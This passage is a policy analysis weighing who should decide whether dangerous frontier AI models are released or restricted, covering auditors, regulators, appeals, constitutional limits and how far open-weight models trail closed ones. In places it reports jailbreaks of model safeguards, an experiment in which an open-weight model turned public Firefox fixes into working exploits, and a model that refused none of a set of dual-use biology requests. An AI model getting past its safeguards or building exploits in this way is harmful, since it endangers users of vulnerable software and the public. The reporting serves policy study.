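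Developers have a bigger advantage before release, when they alone decide who sees the model, and they also know more about internal accidents. Auditors with full access could reduce both advantages, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

A developer, a government laboratory and a private auditor could help settle this by testing the same unreleased model for the same length of time and writing down their conclusions before seeing each other's. If the outsiders repeatedly missed dangerous abilities that the developer found, that would be a good reason to give the developer's judgement more weight. If they found problems that the developer had missed, leaving the decision to the developer would be hard to defend.

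### Who gains money or power?

Developers can profit from releasing a model and sometimes from the publicity of withholding one. Their safeguards can also protect their business. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic at first told Fable 5 users when a request about hacking or biology was passed to a weaker model, but not when a request was passed on to stop rivals from copying Fable 5's skills through distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and hampering open research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on June 11.

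Blocking distillation may slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more to the company, and even its staff may disagree.

Letting a government decide which AI models are dangerous gives it leverage over the companies that make them. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A statute could narrow that power, but a regulator's leaders might still want to please the president or a company that could later hire them.

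Under Ball's scheme, the auditors who certify developers compete for their business, so a lenient auditor might attract the most clients. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they will work only if the government is willing to act against an auditor that large companies like. A regulator could instead assign auditors to companies at random and pay them from a common fund. This would remove the incentive to please clients, but also much of the competition that Ball values.

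Supporters of open models have interests too. Publishing a model's weights can help a company that trails the leaders win users. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos.

The best evidence of independence is a decision that goes against the decision-maker's own interests or preferences. An auditor might fail its biggest client, or a government might clear a model from a company it dislikes, using the same test it applies to companies it favours. A few such cases would be reassuring, but the public would have to see the test results to recognise them.

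### Can anyone find and correct a mistake?

If someone wrongly releases a dangerous model, investigators may later trace an attack to it. The damage from wrongly withholding a useful model is harder to see, because nobody can count the flaws that defenders would have found with it. Officials who expect blame only for attacks therefore tend to restrict too much, while developers that lose sales with each week of delay tend to restrict too little.

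Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. A company can release a withheld model the day after it wins an appeal and can withdraw a model hosted on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release than before a hosted one.

A statutory regulator offers the clearest route of appeal, because a judge can compare its decision with the written criteria. The law could also require private auditors to allow appeals. Brokers disciplined by FINRA, for instance, can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. An applicant refused by a developer has no such route. An international body would probably hear complaints from governments more readily than from companies or researchers.

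Appeals work only if the decision-maker has reliable evidence. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing test results with CAISI if those results can lead to restrictions. It recommends that review thresholds not depend on information that companies volunteer. Congress could also require disclosure and penalize companies that hide results.

A public record of appeals would show how much appeals matter. If independent reviewers saw all the classified evidence and nearly always agreed with the original decisions, secrecy would be less worrying. If they often found that weaker models could do the same thing, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak, the case for a right of appeal would be much stronger.

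### What does the US Constitution allow?

A law requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, write in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. Courts have not settled the question.

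Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval scheme with proper procedures, even if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because it did not guarantee a quick decision or make the censor promptly justify a ban before a judge. An AI law that required a quick decision, written reasons and fast court review would therefore be legally safer than one that let officials delay a model's release indefinitely.

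Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume such a ban on publication unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Working instructions for an attack on a power grid might meet this test, but a paper on training models more efficiently probably would not.

Under the "major questions" doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval scheme therefore needs a new law. Their conclusion favours a regulator created by statute over an executive that stretches export controls to cover AI, although a court could still prove them wrong by upholding an order that uses export controls this way.

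### How fast must a decision be?

The government's June order came one day after Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned officials. A regulator that first had to write a new rule would have needed months or years. Mark and Scher fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, and Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in a regulator.

But only some decisions are urgent. Someone may have to respond to an active attack within hours, whereas a review before release can take weeks, and setting a new threshold can take longer. Congress could set the thresholds in advance, let a regulator apply them to each model, and allow security agencies to issue emergency orders that soon expire. This would let the agencies act quickly in an emergency without putting them in charge of ordinary cases.

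Audits can also be too infrequent. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a House draft that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. If a company released a new model two months after an audit, customers could use it for four months before the next audit. Requiring an audit for major releases would close this gap but delay some harmless models.

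The case for emergency powers would be stronger if the government showed that waiting a week would have let an attacker do serious harm. The Fable 5 order is not yet an example of this, because officials have not published evidence for their suspicion about the Chinese-linked group. A declassified account could make it one, even a year later.

### Does restriction buy enough time to matter?

Restricting a closed model can keep its abilities from attackers only until they can get the same abilities elsewhere, usually from an open-weight model. Restriction can therefore delay attackers by at most about the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. The delay would be shorter if someone stole or jailbroke the closed model.

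*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

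*Open-weight models*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, gives a longer gap of six to seven months for hacking skills. The measurements below cover different models and tests.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skills | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
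| Epoch AI, October 16 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3 | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | Overall | 177 days |

CAISI found a smaller gap in cyber than overall, so open-weight models do not always trail further in hacking. Epoch AI made its estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models on public sale. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so attackers may be further behind the best restricted model than his figures indicate.

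Limiting these abilities to well-meaning users for a few months can still be useful, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was too late to do so. But the period after the gap closes can be worse than the period before. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never past those of the Claude models they tested. Attackers may also pay less, as AISI estimated that a long network attack test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it resembled.

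### Could open-weight developers slow the spread?

Moonshot tried to release a useful model without publishing its full hacking ability. It removed cyberattack material, including reinforcement learning exercises, from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming skills. Baptista reports that the company did not want to publish the weights of a model that was better at hacking than the strongest existing models.

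Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the released model scored 81%, while a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

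The cuts also did little to limit what attackers can download, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If every open-weight developer made similar cuts, the gap in cyber might grow by some months, but it might not grow at all if people could cheaply train the missing skills back in. Researchers could test this by giving a small team the published weights and a modest budget, then measuring how much of the lost 9.5 points the team recovers.

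### What are a few months worth to people patching software?

The value of a delay depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Suppose defenders have a repair ready on the first day of the delay. Half of the remaining vulnerable copies might get the repair every two weeks if the product is a browser that updates itself, but only every 26 weeks if it is a hospital device.

| Copies still vulnerable | Browser | Hospital device |
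|---|---|---|
| After 13 weeks | About 1% | About 71% |
| After 28 weeks | Almost none | About 47% |

Three months is enough for nearly all the browser's users to update. The hospital benefits more from each extra month, but almost half of its devices would still be vulnerable after six and a half months. Restriction alone cannot protect organisations that take years to update, so they also need money, staff and replacement equipment.

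Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Programmers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox this way. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to steal files from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page.

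The attacks were harder to set up than that price suggests. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox experiments, and attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. The team spent a similar amount on Chrome, but the model failed against it.

The experiment shows that early access can backfire if defenders find flaws faster than they can ship fixes. Each published fix gives anyone with a capable open-weight model a clue to the flaw. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the model's fastest attack took 12 hours.

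We would therefore learn more about the value of restriction from figures on how quickly people install repairs than from another comparison of test scores. A limited release would be worth its drawbacks if most important systems were repaired before open models caught up with closed ones. The case for wider access would be stronger if most were not, or if attacks did not rise after GLM-5.3 became available in August.

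### Why biology may differ

Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen as quickly as Mozilla can patch a browser. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed quickly, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in the United States, and most people waited longer for a dose. A delay of three to six months would rarely be enough to develop and distribute a new defence.

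Briefly restricting access to a model achieves little if defenders cannot finish their work before the restriction ends. But fewer people need help with dangerous viruses than need to find software flaws, so a long restriction on help with viruses would deprive fewer defenders. An attacker using a virus also needs materials and laboratory skill, so governments can intervene in other ways, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

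Long restrictions on access are possible only if open-weight developers also hold back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use biology requests in the test. For biology, what developers leave out of an open-weight model's training may therefore matter more than who is allowed to use a closed one.

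A new laboratory trial could show how urgent this is. If novices using the best open-weight models of late 2026 still could not complete the work, governments would have more time to build defences and less reason to restrict research. If many of them succeeded, even strong supporters of open models would have reason to want a review before developers published the next weights.
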